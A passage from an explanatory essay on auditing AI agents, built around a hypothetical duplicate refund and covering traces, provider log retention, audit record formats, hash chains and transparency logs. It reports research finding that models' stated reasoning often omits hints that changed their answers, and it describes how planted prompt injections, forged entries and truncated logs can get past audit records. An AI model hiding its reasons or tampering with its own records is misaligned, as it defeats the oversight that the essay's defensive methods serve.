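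The cause may also lie outside the trace. Many agents keep notes between conversations, and Nian and colleagues cite work on agents that serve several users from shared storage, where material meant for one user can affect another even without an attacker. The trace of the affected user's conversation would show the agent reading a note, but an investigator would need the earlier conversation to learn where the note came from.

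Provenance records are meant to make such links explicit by storing where each piece of data came from and which steps used it. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to agents by extending PROV, a web standard for describing data, the activities that use or produce it, and the parties responsible. It links prompts, model responses and tool results in one graph, so an investigator can trace a refund back to the response that requested it, then to the prompt behind that response and the tool results in that prompt. The investigator could also trace the note in shared storage directly to the conversation that produced it. Within a single model call, the graph is no more informative than a trace. It shows that the model received the email and the policy together, but not which one influenced the response.

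An investigator could test this by running the step again without the email, using a simulated refund tool so that the test doesn't pay out more money. Model outputs vary from run to run, so the investigator would need many runs both with and without the email. The OpenTelemetry fields include the seed and temperature, two settings that affect this randomness, but according to OpenTelemetry, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". If the agent issued a refund in 80 of 100 runs with the email and in 3 of 100 without it, that would be strong evidence that the email tends to cause refunds. It would be slightly weaker evidence that the email caused the original refund, because the agent might have issued that one anyway.

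### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write some reasoning before they act, and a runtime that captures content may store it with the rest of the output. Before the second refund call, the model might have written that the request timed out, that the refund therefore did not go through, and that it should try again. This text may not be the model's actual reason for the call, even though it looks like the missing explanation.

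If nobody altered it, the record shows only that the model produced this reasoning before it made the call. The reasoning is itself model output, and the runtime can't check whether it describes what led to the call. Some model providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, so the runtime's copy may not be the original.

Experiments give good reason to be cautious about a model's stated reasoning, which can be fluent and sensible yet leave out what changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. These rates may not hold for a current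 agent, because newer models have replaced both and answering exam questions is a different task from issuing refunds.

This makes a factor's absence from the reasoning particularly weak evidence that it had no influence. If the reasoning before the unrequested refund mentions an instruction in the customer's email, an auditor can use repeated runs to test whether the instruction caused the refund. If the reasoning mentions only the returns policy, the email may still have been the cause.

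Reasoning is more useful when it contains a factual claim that someone can check elsewhere. The model wrote that the first refund for order 8841 did not go through. The payment company's log may show whether that was true, whatever role the belief played in the decision to try again.

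## What provider-side logs show

After the timeout, the model had no information showing whether the first refund for order 8841 had gone through. The model provider and the payment company may each have records of the part of the run they handled.

### What a model provider can record

The runtime called the model three times. With the long inputs shortened, the model provider's log might read:

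```
10:02:11  request=M1  model=example-model-2026-08
          received: instructions, tool list, employee's message
          returned: create_refund order=8841 amount=240   call=A1
10:02:44  request=M2  model=example-model-2026-08
          received: the above, plus result of A1: timeout
          returned: create_refund order=8841 amount=240   call=B2
10:02:46  request=M3  model=example-model-2026-08
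          received: the above, plus result of B2: succeeded
          returned: report of one refund
```

This log can contain the exact input, whereas the shop's own recorder may have shortened or filtered it. The shop also can't easily alter the provider's copy. If the shop claimed that its standing instructions told the agent never to repeat a refund, an investigator could check that against the provider's copy. OpenAI offers dated model versions such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and an investigator who wants to rerun the 10:02:44 step needs the one that handled it.

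The provider knows what happened after each tool call only from what the runtime passed back. If the runtime had sent an invented result, the provider would have stored it. If the runtime had crashed at 10:02:46, the log would end with a proposed refund and no result. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* states the same limit for sessions on users' own machines. Anthropic captures these sessions as requests reach its servers, so the transcripts show what its model Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device".

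A model provider can observe more when it runs the tools itself. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes a command-line tool that runs in the customer's environment from a code-execution tool that runs in Anthropic's containers, where Anthropic can observe the execution directly. Anthropic also sells a service called Managed Agents, in which it normally hosts the agent's sessions and stores their transcripts. Even then, if the agent called an outside payment company, Anthropic would have only that company's reply.

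Model providers also run classifiers, programs that rate text for signs of misuse. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can include the classifiers' outputs alongside prompts and responses. These outputs may explain why the provider blocked a request or suspended an account, but the classifiers would probably not flag a duplicate refund.

The provider may also have the model's full reasoning, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers can't read. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the reasoning text that customers receive is always a summary written by a different model. Many newer Claude models return no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for the summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers receive a count of the reasoning tokens (the small units of text a model produces) and can request a summary.

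Both companies can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the runtime can pass it back with the next request. The shop may therefore have an encrypted copy of the reasoning behind the second refund, which it can't read. Anthropic's servers decrypt such copies to reconstruct the original text. A saved copy could outlast Anthropic's own log, but only Anthropic could decrypt it, and only if it still had the key. Like any recorded reasoning, the full text would still be weak evidence of why the model acted.

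### What a service provider can record

The payment company's log of incoming requests might contain two lines:

```
10:02:14  request=P1  key=shop-agents  refund order=8841 amount=240 USD
          caller disconnected after 30 s
10:02:45  request=P2  key=shop-agents  refund order=8841 amount=240 USD
          reply=succeeded
```

The first line shows that the first refund request reached the payment company with the right order number and amount, which the shop's records couldn't show. The line doesn't show whether the company paid the money, because a caller can disconnect before, during or after processing.

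A payment company keeps a ledger, separate from its request log, with an entry for each movement of money. Engineers use the request log to find faults and may delete it after a few weeks. The ledger is the company's account of what it has paid and what it owes, so the company normally keeps it much longer. An investigator who asks only for "the logs" may receive the request log but not the ledger. Similarly, a code host has a request log and a history of changes to the code, and an email company has a request log and a record of deliveries.

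Without the employee's message, the payment company's two lines can't show that one of the refunds was unwanted. A shop might have good reason to refund 240 dollars twice on a large order. The model provider's log contains the request for a single refund, but M2 and P2 share no identifier that would link the two logs.

An agent that uses several tools leaves records at several service providers, each with its own deletion rules. OpenAI warns that when its interface calls an outside tool server, that server's operator decides how long to store the data it receives. Anthropic similarly warns that website publishers may log the addresses an agent fetches.

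### How long model providers keep content

A company that builds its own agent normally reaches the model through an API, an interface for programs. Providers' retention periods for API traffic differ from those for their workplace products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise. The table draws on the documentation above, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* and OpenAI's guide to its compliance platform.

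| Kind of data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API prompts and responses | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | At most 30 days; not retained by default, according to its developer documentation |
| API content for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model families | Not applicable | 30 days, as a condition of use |
| Content linked to misuse | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
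| Agent sessions hosted by the provider | Stored agent data until deleted | Until the customer deletes them |
| Administrative events | No fixed period and no guarantee | 6 years |
| Records from workplace products | 30 days in the compliance log | 6 years by default for sessions on users' machines |

Besides its abuse-monitoring logs, OpenAI stores each response from its Responses API, the interface it recommends for reasoning models, for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Anthropic describes its own default differently on two pages. Its help page says it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, while its developer documentation says it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain models. An investigator should therefore request records quickly, though they may already have been deleted or never have been kept.

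Model providers keep this data mainly to detect misuse, and the retention periods reflect that. A provider could keep a conversation about making a weapon for two years but would delete an ordinary refund conversation within a month. Yet many mistakes by agents look like ordinary business. If a customer notices a wrong refund on a bank statement six weeks later, the model provider has probably deleted its copy of the conversation, even if the payment company still has its ledger.

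When a company rents a model through a cloud service, who holds the logs may depend on the service. According to Anthropic's documentation, the data processor (the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf) is Anthropic on Microsoft's Foundry and Amazon on Bedrock. Google sells two versions of Claude, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google, and the processor is the company that manages the version. Two customers using the same model on Google's cloud may therefore have to request the same kind of log from different companies, under different retention terms.

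### Zero retention

Some businesses don't want the provider to store anything. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have duties of confidentiality that make it risky for an outside company to hold a copy of their data. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention to customers they approve. Under OpenAI's version, the abuse-monitoring logs exclude customer content, and the Responses API ignores any request to store a response. Under its standard version, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer.

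For order 8841, a zero-retention agreement would normally remove the lines for M1, M2 and M3, but not everything would be lost. Anthropic, for example, still retains the results of its safety classifiers and may keep flagged content for up to two years. The agreement also excludes some features that need storage to work, such as uploaded files and batch jobs. Anthropic's interface generally doesn't block these features for customers with its standard agreement, so a shop with "zero retention" may have left data with the provider without realising it. That would be bad for confidentiality but useful to an investigator.

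In 2026 these agreements came under strain for the most capable models. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention requirement with Fable 5. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction and discarding it immediately isn't enough, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found the requirement hard to accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a safety system that would avoid the need for retention.

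OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems search it for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI staff receive the alert's category and severity but not the text. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content for an appeal or an investigation. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

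In September, Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, members of a financial-security group that includes the largest American banks helped define who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data.

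Both designs probably help a company investigate its own agent, because it would have stored model traffic that the provider might otherwise have deleted. They are worse for anyone who distrusts the company. A model provider's log is useful in a dispute largely because the company can't change or withhold it. A copy in the company's own cloud account, under its own keys, loses that advantage unless someone else can check that it is complete and unaltered.

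### What business customers can retrieve

A provider's compliance interface may not return a conversation even when the provider has stored it. Anthropic's *Compliance API* gives a sample record from the Activity Feed, a list of events in a customer's organisation. The record shows that a user created a chat and includes the time, the user's email and network addresses, the browser and the chat's identifier, but none of the chat's text.

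Customers of Claude Enterprise can retrieve the text separately, including transcripts from coding and office tools. The transcripts contain prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results, but not the model's reasoning or the definitions of the tools it could use. By default, Anthropic cuts each tool input and each text entry in a tool result after 10,000 bytes, or about 10,000 characters of plain English, so an agent that read a long contract could appear to have read only its first few pages. Customers can request a limit of up to about a megabyte instead.

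None of this would help with the refund if the shop's agent calls Claude with an API key, as most custom-built agents do, because Anthropic's compliance interface returns no prompts or responses for those calls. OpenAI's audit log for API customers also excludes the content of requests. It covers administrative events, such as the creation of a key or a change in a user's role. OpenAI's compliance platform for ChatGPT Enterprise does cover conversations, in log files that OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes as immutable, but customers have to download them within 30 days.

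Providers' log interfaces work best for employees who use the provider's own products and worst for agents that a company has built itself. A company with its own agents has to store a copy of the model traffic, or at least the request identifiers, so that it can ask the provider about specific calls while the provider still has the records.

Anthropic starts recording most administrative events only when the customer switches the interface on, and it can't recover earlier ones. Customers also have to switch on OpenAI's API audit log. Once it is on, an administrator can't turn it off without asking OpenAI's support staff, which makes it harder for someone inside the customer's company to hide a change.

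A provider's log can have unintended gaps. In November 2025, OpenAI split one internal service into several and left out a setting that one of them needed to publish audit events. Events from that service were missing from the log until 19 February 2026, when customers reported the problem. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have raised an alarm. The loss affected eighteen types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys.

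The missing events never reached OpenAI's log, so the log's immutability did not protect them. OpenAI rebuilt many of the entries from its databases, but it had no other copy of the field that identifies who performed each action. For some types of change, it could recover only the latest version. A customer investigating an agent's key from that period might learn that the key existed but not who created it. OpenAI advised customers to consult their own identity and change-management records.

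### Who can obtain the logs

The provider's customer has the easiest access to its logs, and in the refund case that customer is the shop. The person waiting for the refund has no contract with the model provider and may have none with the payment company. The shop can share all, some or none of what it receives. It can also invite an independent investigator, who will see only what the shop and the providers agree to release. A person who distrusts the shop may need a regulator or a court to compel disclosure.

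Courts can override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted evidence of whether ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to keep conversations that users had deleted or expected it to delete. The order also covered ordinary API traffic, so it affected businesses uninvolved in the case. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended that September.

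The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to preserve. In a dispute over an agent, a court could likewise order a provider to keep its transcripts, but it couldn't restore any that the provider had already deleted or never stored. Regulators couldn't recover those records either, whatever their legal powers. Some laws set minimum retention periods for certain companies, which could help if they cover the record in question. Disclosure is a separate step from preservation, and a provider may have to keep a log for months before a judge decides who can read it and how much of other people's information to remove first.

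### When the provider is a party to the dispute

In the New York Times case, OpenAI was the defendant and also held the evidence. The same could easily happen with agents. If the shop blamed the model for treating a timeout as a failed refund, and the provider replied that the shop had instructed the model to retry, the provider's log would no longer come from a disinterested outsider.

The shop can then check the provider's records against its own. If both have stored the input for M2 and the copies match, neither can credibly claim that the model received something else. If the copies differ, the court at least knows that one of them is wrong. A shop without its own copy has to rely on the provider's. In either case, the shop can't check the full reasoning, since it never had a readable version. The payment company would be in a similar position if the shop accused it of processing a request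 that it should have rejected as a duplicate.

Anthropic's Activity Feed includes an event type for access to customer data by Anthropic employees. Anthropic records these events for organisations enrolled in its Access Transparency programme, even when the rest of the feed is off. The events can show a customer that someone at Anthropic looked at its data, but they are weaker evidence when Anthropic is the party under suspicion, because Anthropic writes these entries too.

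### When the deployer runs the model itself

If the shop runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its own machines, no outside company has a copy of the log, and nobody deletes it after 30 days unless the shop does. If a hosting company runs the model for the shop, that company receives the inputs and can log them like any other model provider.

An organization that runs the model itself can record more than a customer of a closed model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how the company's open-weight gpt-oss models put their full reasoning, which its hosted models don't make available, in a separate part of the output. The organization has to save this reasoning as the model produces it, because OpenAI tells developers to drop it from later inputs once the model has given its final answer. An organization that stores only the last input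 of a conversation would therefore lose the reasoning from earlier turns.

The shop also has to prove which model it ran. A hosted provider can at least state which version handled a request, but a shop can retrain a downloaded model or replace it after an incident. The shop could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file with each run so an auditor could check whether a file produced later is the same one, but the fingerprint would still come from the shop. The payment company's records don't depend on where the model runs, so for order 8841 they might be the only records from outside the shop.

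## What a complete audit chain must contain

Even if the shop obtained every log for order 8841, it would still have to match up the entries. The employee's request for one refund and the payment company's entry for a second one are in different files, and neither file refers to the other. An audit chain must link such entries and contain the fields needed to answer the auditor's questions. Protection against tampering comes after that, because protecting a record that lacks the refund amount doesn't help an auditor who needs it.

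### Four types of record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four types of record. Kühlewind and Birkholz first published the draft in May, and the September version cited here expires on 11 March 2027.

- An interaction record covers what passes between a person and an agent, such as prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. It can also cover a conversation between two agents.
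- An action record covers a call to a tool or service.
- A delegation record covers the transfer of authority from one party to another, with its scope and limits.
- An authorisation transition record covers a change in what the agent may do, such as a new approval, a narrower scope or a revocation.

Transitions get their own type because an agent's permissions can change several times during a run. An auditor can read the transitions in sequence to work out which permissions were in force at any moment. A gateway's "allowed" entry shows only that a permission existed when the call arrived.

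All four types carry a shared context. It includes a correlation identifier, which the draft calls a trace identifier, and a parent identifier, which names the earlier event that led to this one. It also names the acting party and the party it acts for. Suppose the shop's agent may normally refund up to 200 dollars and a manager approves a higher limit for order 8841. The records might then look like this, with the trace identifier T1 on every line:

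```
int-1   interaction    parent=none    employee-17 asks for one refund, order 8841
del-1   delegation     parent=int-1   employee-17 -> support-agent, scope=refunds
auth-1  authorisation  parent=int-1   limit 200 -> 240, approved by manager-3
act-1   action         parent=int-1   create_refund order=8841 amount=240
act-2   action         parent=int-1   create_refund order=8841 amount=240
```

Two action records now point to a request for one refund, so an auditor can find the discrepancy without reading the whole conversation.

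Links matter more when the agents belong to different companies. In an example from the draft, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the traveller needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake. The agency's request to the airline would help identify it, if somebody recorded the request under the same trace identifier.

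The draft is unclear about who writes the action record. In one passage the agent writes it, but in another it is made where the call takes effect, which for a refund would be the tool or the payment company. An auditor would trust these two records very differently.

The field names are placeholders, and the draft has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kühlewind requested a session to form a working group on the subject, and the IETF declined on 6 July.

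In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) record each action in one entry with eight fields. Two separate fields hold the tool call that the model proposed and the command that actually ran. The other six hold the policy check, the human approval, the observed effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code, and the delegation. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between providers.

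Labelled fields also make records easier to search. The researchers planted a prompt injection (a hidden instruction in a document the agent reads) in a simulated log and looked for the policy check on the harmful action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the labelled field returned just the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the searches, so an experienced investigator might do better with the ordinary log.

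### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues begin with the verdict an auditor must reach, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is either "comply" or "violate", r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ is the protection of the record against changes. They give each part its own condition and two measures.

| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
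|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and the earliest time the record reveals it |
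| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsible parties; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to check it |

For order 8841, suppose the relevant actions are the manager's approval and the two refund calls. A trace with OpenTelemetry's default settings contains both calls but not the approval, so it covers two of three actions. If the auditor needs the order number, amount, time and result of each call, the trace has the time and result (a timeout) of the first call but only the time of the second, which is three of eight fields, or 0.375. Capturing the content of tool calls adds the other five fields and raises this fraction to 1, but coverage stays at two thirds because the manager approved the refund in another system.

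Under this definition, a run is auditable if the measures reach thresholds that suit the deployment. Detection delay, chain length and checking time don't count towards the definition. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a shop could choose low ones and declare its agent auditable. A high average can also include a serious failure. An agent with complete chains for 999 of 1,000 refunds scores 0.999 on attribution, even if the remaining refund is the one in dispute.

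### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The shop's rule that refunds above 200 dollars need prior approval illustrates Nian and colleagues' proof about missing fields. The rule is π, and F is the set of fields it needs, which are the amount, the approval, the time of the approval and the time of the refund. S is the set of steps whose records could help show whether the rule was followed, which are the refund calls and any approval steps.

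A verdict of "comply" or "violate" requires every field in F to appear somewhere in the records of S. If any field appears in none of them, the result is ⊥, the symbol for undecidable.

| What the record contains | Result for the rule |
|---|---|
| Both refund calls and the approval, with times but no amounts | Undecidable |
| Both refund calls, with times and amounts, but nothing about approvals | Undecidable |
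| Refund calls, amounts, the approval and all the times | No field is missing |

The shop therefore has to decide what to record before the incident, because no later analysis can supply a field that left no trace.

An auditor may be unable to settle the question even when the record has every field. If S contains the amount of the second refund but not the first, the amount field is present, but the auditor can't apply the rule to the first refund. If a single approval is followed by two refunds, the auditor also has to know which one the manager approved. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that each approval carry a signature tied to the specific action, which would identify the approved refund.

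The definition is also too strict in one respect. If the record shows a refund of 150 dollars and nothing about approvals, the rule clearly doesn't apply. The definition still gives ⊥, because it requires every field, even those that don't affect the result. This seems easy to fix, and the practical lesson about choosing fields early would still hold.

Some published formats would fail the 200-dollar test. The sample action record by Kühlewind and Birkholz names the service and the operation but has no field for the arguments, so the amounts in the refund records above are an addition. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log for privacy reasons. The log instead contains a hash of a tool call's parameters, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data that nobody can feasibly turn back into the data.

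An auditor with Sharif's log would therefore need the parameters from a separate store. If the shop had deleted them, the auditor might still recover the amount by guessing, since a computer can quickly hash every amount up to 1,000 dollars and compare the results with the log. This works only if the auditor knows all the other parameters exactly. These details come from the March version of the draft, which Sharif replaced in August. Of the three designs, only Agent Flight Recorder includes the arguments in its entries, and it can encrypt them.

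The result covers only rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues give "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a rule it does not cover. A person or another model has to judge whether the text follows such a rule, and complete fields only provide the material for that judgment.

### Joining the logs and correcting the clocks

The logs for order 8841 currently have few identifiers in common. The gateway and the runtime both record session 5502, and the runtime and the model provider both record the call identifiers A1 and B2. The payment company records the order number, the amount and the shop's key, which are the same for both refunds.

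Now suppose that every system stores the trace identifier T1 and the parent of each step. Suppose also that the payment company's clock is 35 seconds fast. The joined record would be:

| Step | Parent | Log | Entry | Local identifier | Time in that log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Chat window | Request for one refund of 240 dollars | employee-17 | 10:02:10 |
| 2 | 1 | Model provider | First refund call returned | M1, A1 | 10:02:11 |
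| 3 | 2 | Runtime | First call sent; timeout after 30 s | 5502, A1 | 10:02:14 |
| 4 | 3 | Gateway | First call allowed | 5502 | 10:02:14 |
| 5 | 4 | Payment company | First request received; caller disconnected | P1 | 10:02:49 |
| 6 | 3 | Model provider | Second refund call returned | M2, B2 | 10:02:44 |
| 7 | 6 | Runtime | Second call sent; reply "succeeded" | 5502, B2 | 10:02:45 |
| 8 | 7 | Gateway | Second call allowed | 5502 | 10:02:45 |
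| 9 | 8 | Payment company | Second request received; reply "succeeded" | P2 | 10:03:20 |
| 10 | 7 | Model provider | Report of one refund returned | M3 | 10:02:46 |

Without T1 and the parents, an investigator would probably sort the entries by time. P1 would appear four seconds after the second refund call and look like its result. P2 would appear 34 seconds after the agent's report of one refund, as if someone else had made another refund. The investigator would count the requests correctly but be wrong about what caused each one.

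The parent column gives the correct order whatever the clocks show, because a request can't arrive before someone sends it. The column only establishes the order if the parents are specific enough. In the earlier list of records, act-1 and act-2 both have the employee's request as their parent, so an auditor can tell that both came after the request but not which came first.

If the identifiers are missing, the intervals between entries may help match the records. The two refund calls are 31 seconds apart in the runtime's log, and so are P1 and P2 in the payment company's log, which suggests that the clocks differ by a constant amount. A run with a single refund would have no interval to compare.

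The manager's approval isn't in the table because the ticketing system never received T1. Suppose that system logged the approval at 10:02:10, four seconds before the first refund call. If its clock is six seconds slow, the manager approved the refund at 10:02:16, and the first call broke the rule about prior approval. Sharif would require the shop to synchronise its clocks over the network and raise an alert when they differ by more than 100 milliseconds, which would be enough to catch this error. The shop can't impose this on the payment company, but it can compare its own times with those in the company's replies.

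Getting the payment company to store T1 is harder than creating it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest sending the context in web request headers, but note that the existing web standard for trace identifiers would need additions for identity, delegation and permissions. Until outside companies support something like this, a shop could put T1 in a reference field on the refund, if the payment company offers one.

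Faulty or hostile software could also attach T1 to a request from a different task. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an alternative in which the access token contains the trace and parent identifiers. Since the authorisation server signs the token, the gateway can detect any change the runtime makes to the identifiers, but the runtime could still use the token for the wrong request.

### What a hash chain detects

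Once the record has the right contents, the auditor needs a way to tell whether anyone has changed them. The usual method is a hash chain. It relies on a hash function H, such as SHA-256, which always gives the same output for the same input and for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. For each record r, the chain stores

```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)
```

where `||` means that the two pieces are joined end to end and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point. To check the file, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

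Suppose the runtime stores five records for the refund: the employee's request (r1), the first refund call (r2), the timeout (r3), the second refund call (r4) and the reply "succeeded" (r5).

| Change to the file | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the amount in r2 from 240 to 24 | The recalculated h2 doesn't match the stored h2 |
| Someone removes r3 | The hash of h2 and r4 doesn't match the stored h4 |
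| Someone removes r4 and r5 | No mismatch, because r1 to r3 still match h1 to h3 |

A dishonest party here would want to cut records from the end of the file. The shortened file would appear complete, showing one refund call that timed out and no sign of a second. An auditor can detect the cut only by learning from another source that the file should have five records or end in h5.

The other two changes are also detectable only if the person who made them was careless or had limited access. H is public, so someone who can rewrite the whole file can change r2 and recalculate h2 to h5, and the new chain will pass the check. A copy of a later hash held by someone else would expose the change. If the customer's lawyer received h5 on the day of the refund, the rebuilt chain will end in a different value from the lawyer's copy.

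The law sometimes requires companies to delete a record, for example when a person asks them to erase personal data. Sharif replaces the deleted record with a stub that contains the reason, the date of deletion and the original record's hash. An auditor can then still check the rest of the chain and see that a record is missing, but can't tell whether the stated reason was the real one.

### Signatures, witnesses and transparency logs

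A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the runtime signs h5, an intruder without the secret key can rewrite the stored file but can't produce a valid signature for the new ending.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels. Level 0 has no protection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but nothing binds their contents. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. The scale doesn't cover who holds the signing key, which matters in a dispute. If the shop's runtime signs the record, the shop can rebuild the chain and sign it again, so a level 3 record might do little to reassure the customer.

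In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, and the agent never has the key. This stops an agent from forging its own record, but the shop could still forge entries if it operates the platform.

Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old record protects it only against later changes. If the shop signs its log for order 8841 when the customer complains, the signature doesn't show whether the log was altered in the weeks before.

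An outside witness solves both problems by receiving a hash soon after the event. The witness only has to keep h5 and its arrival time and produce them later, without needing to read the records. A timestamping authority offers a similar service by signing a hash together with the time.

A dishonest shop could still keep two chains that each pass their own check, and give one to the customer and the other to its bank. Researchers call this a fork or equivocation, and it can be detected only by comparing the two versions. A transparency log, which is a list that can only grow, makes the comparison possible. Readers can check that the operator hasn't removed anything or given different readers different versions. Whoever adds an entry gets a receipt for its place in the list.

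Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish this from attestation, which is evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record. Attestation could show that the shop was running an unmodified gateway when it recorded the refund. The transparency log shows that the record existed, in its present form, when the shop registered it.

### Tests of a complete design

Agent Flight Recorder combines these methods. It links its entries in a hash chain and divides them into batches, which held 100 entries in most of the tests. For each batch it builds a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry was in a batch of 100, the shop supplies only seven other hashes and none of the other entries.

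The recorder also chains the batches. For each batch t with root M_t, it calculates R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1}) and publishes R_t on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. If someone removes a whole batch, the next published value will not match the one recalculated from the remaining batches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions and measured how often each version of the system noticed.

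| Tampering | Ordinary log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a forked history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90 per cent figure means the chain missed one of the ten positions, the last event in the log. In this design each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, so no entry stores the hash of the last one. The program behaved as expected from the mathematics, and testing other positions would have given different percentages.

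The perfect scores also depend on the size of the log. The 10,000 events fill exactly 100 batches, so none were left in an unfinished batch. A live agent could have up to 99 recent events in an unfinished batch, which are the ones someone covering up a fresh mistake would want to change. The researchers acknowledge this weakness for cuts from the end of the log. If an intruder has taken over the machine, detecting those cuts requires a copy of the log on another machine.

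The overhead was small. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20.3 for an ordinary log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the program had to finish a batch and sign it. On 38 events from a real coding agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median.

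Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, based on projections from a test network and assumed prices. Smaller batches cost more but shorten the period in which someone could change records undetected. At one event per second, batches of ten shorten that period from 100 seconds to 10 and raise the low-fee cost to about $23.

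The researchers argue that a public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. They think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal audits, and that parties with a contract can name a transparency log or timestamping authority in it. That seems right for the shop and the payment company, but a customer of the shop has no such contract and is a more plausible user of a public blockchain.

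Even so, the customer would have to know which blockchain account belongs to the shop and still need the shop to hand over the entries themselves. The study also didn't test a transparency log or timestamping authority, so it doesn't show how much better the blockchain is than these cheaper alternatives.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Suppose the agent issues a third refund from a command line, bypassing both the gateway and the refund tool. The existing records still pass every check of their hashes, signatures and receipts, because nobody has changed them. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals for this reason. Their system protects the events that reach the recorder, but it can't show that every event reached it.

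The same methods can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, such as the ones Dai and colleagues caused a runtime to write and seal. If an intruder takes over the machine at noon, hashes published before noon protect the earlier records, but the intruder can add well-formed false entries from then on.

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions. If a log contains entries 1, 2, 4 and 5, entry 3 was lost or deleted. But an action that never reached the recorder, such as a refund, gets no number and leaves no gap. Sequence numbers work better if the gateway numbers each call before letting it through and the runtime has to store the same number. It is then easy to find a call that is in the gateway's log but missing from the runtime's.

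Markers at the start and end of a run help an auditor detect when records have been removed from the end of the log. Sharif opens each session with a record that includes the enabled tools and a hash of the agent's configuration. The closing record contains a hash over the whole session and should also give the number of records. If the last two refund records disappear along with the closing record, an auditor can at least tell that the log stops early. An agent that crashes should record the gap after it restarts. If it never does, the monitoring system should close the session and mark it as failed.

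A person who controls the log could write a new closing record with a lower count. A crash and a deliberate truncation also look alike at first. The markers therefore need the same protection as the rest of the log, ideally with a witness holding the closing hash.

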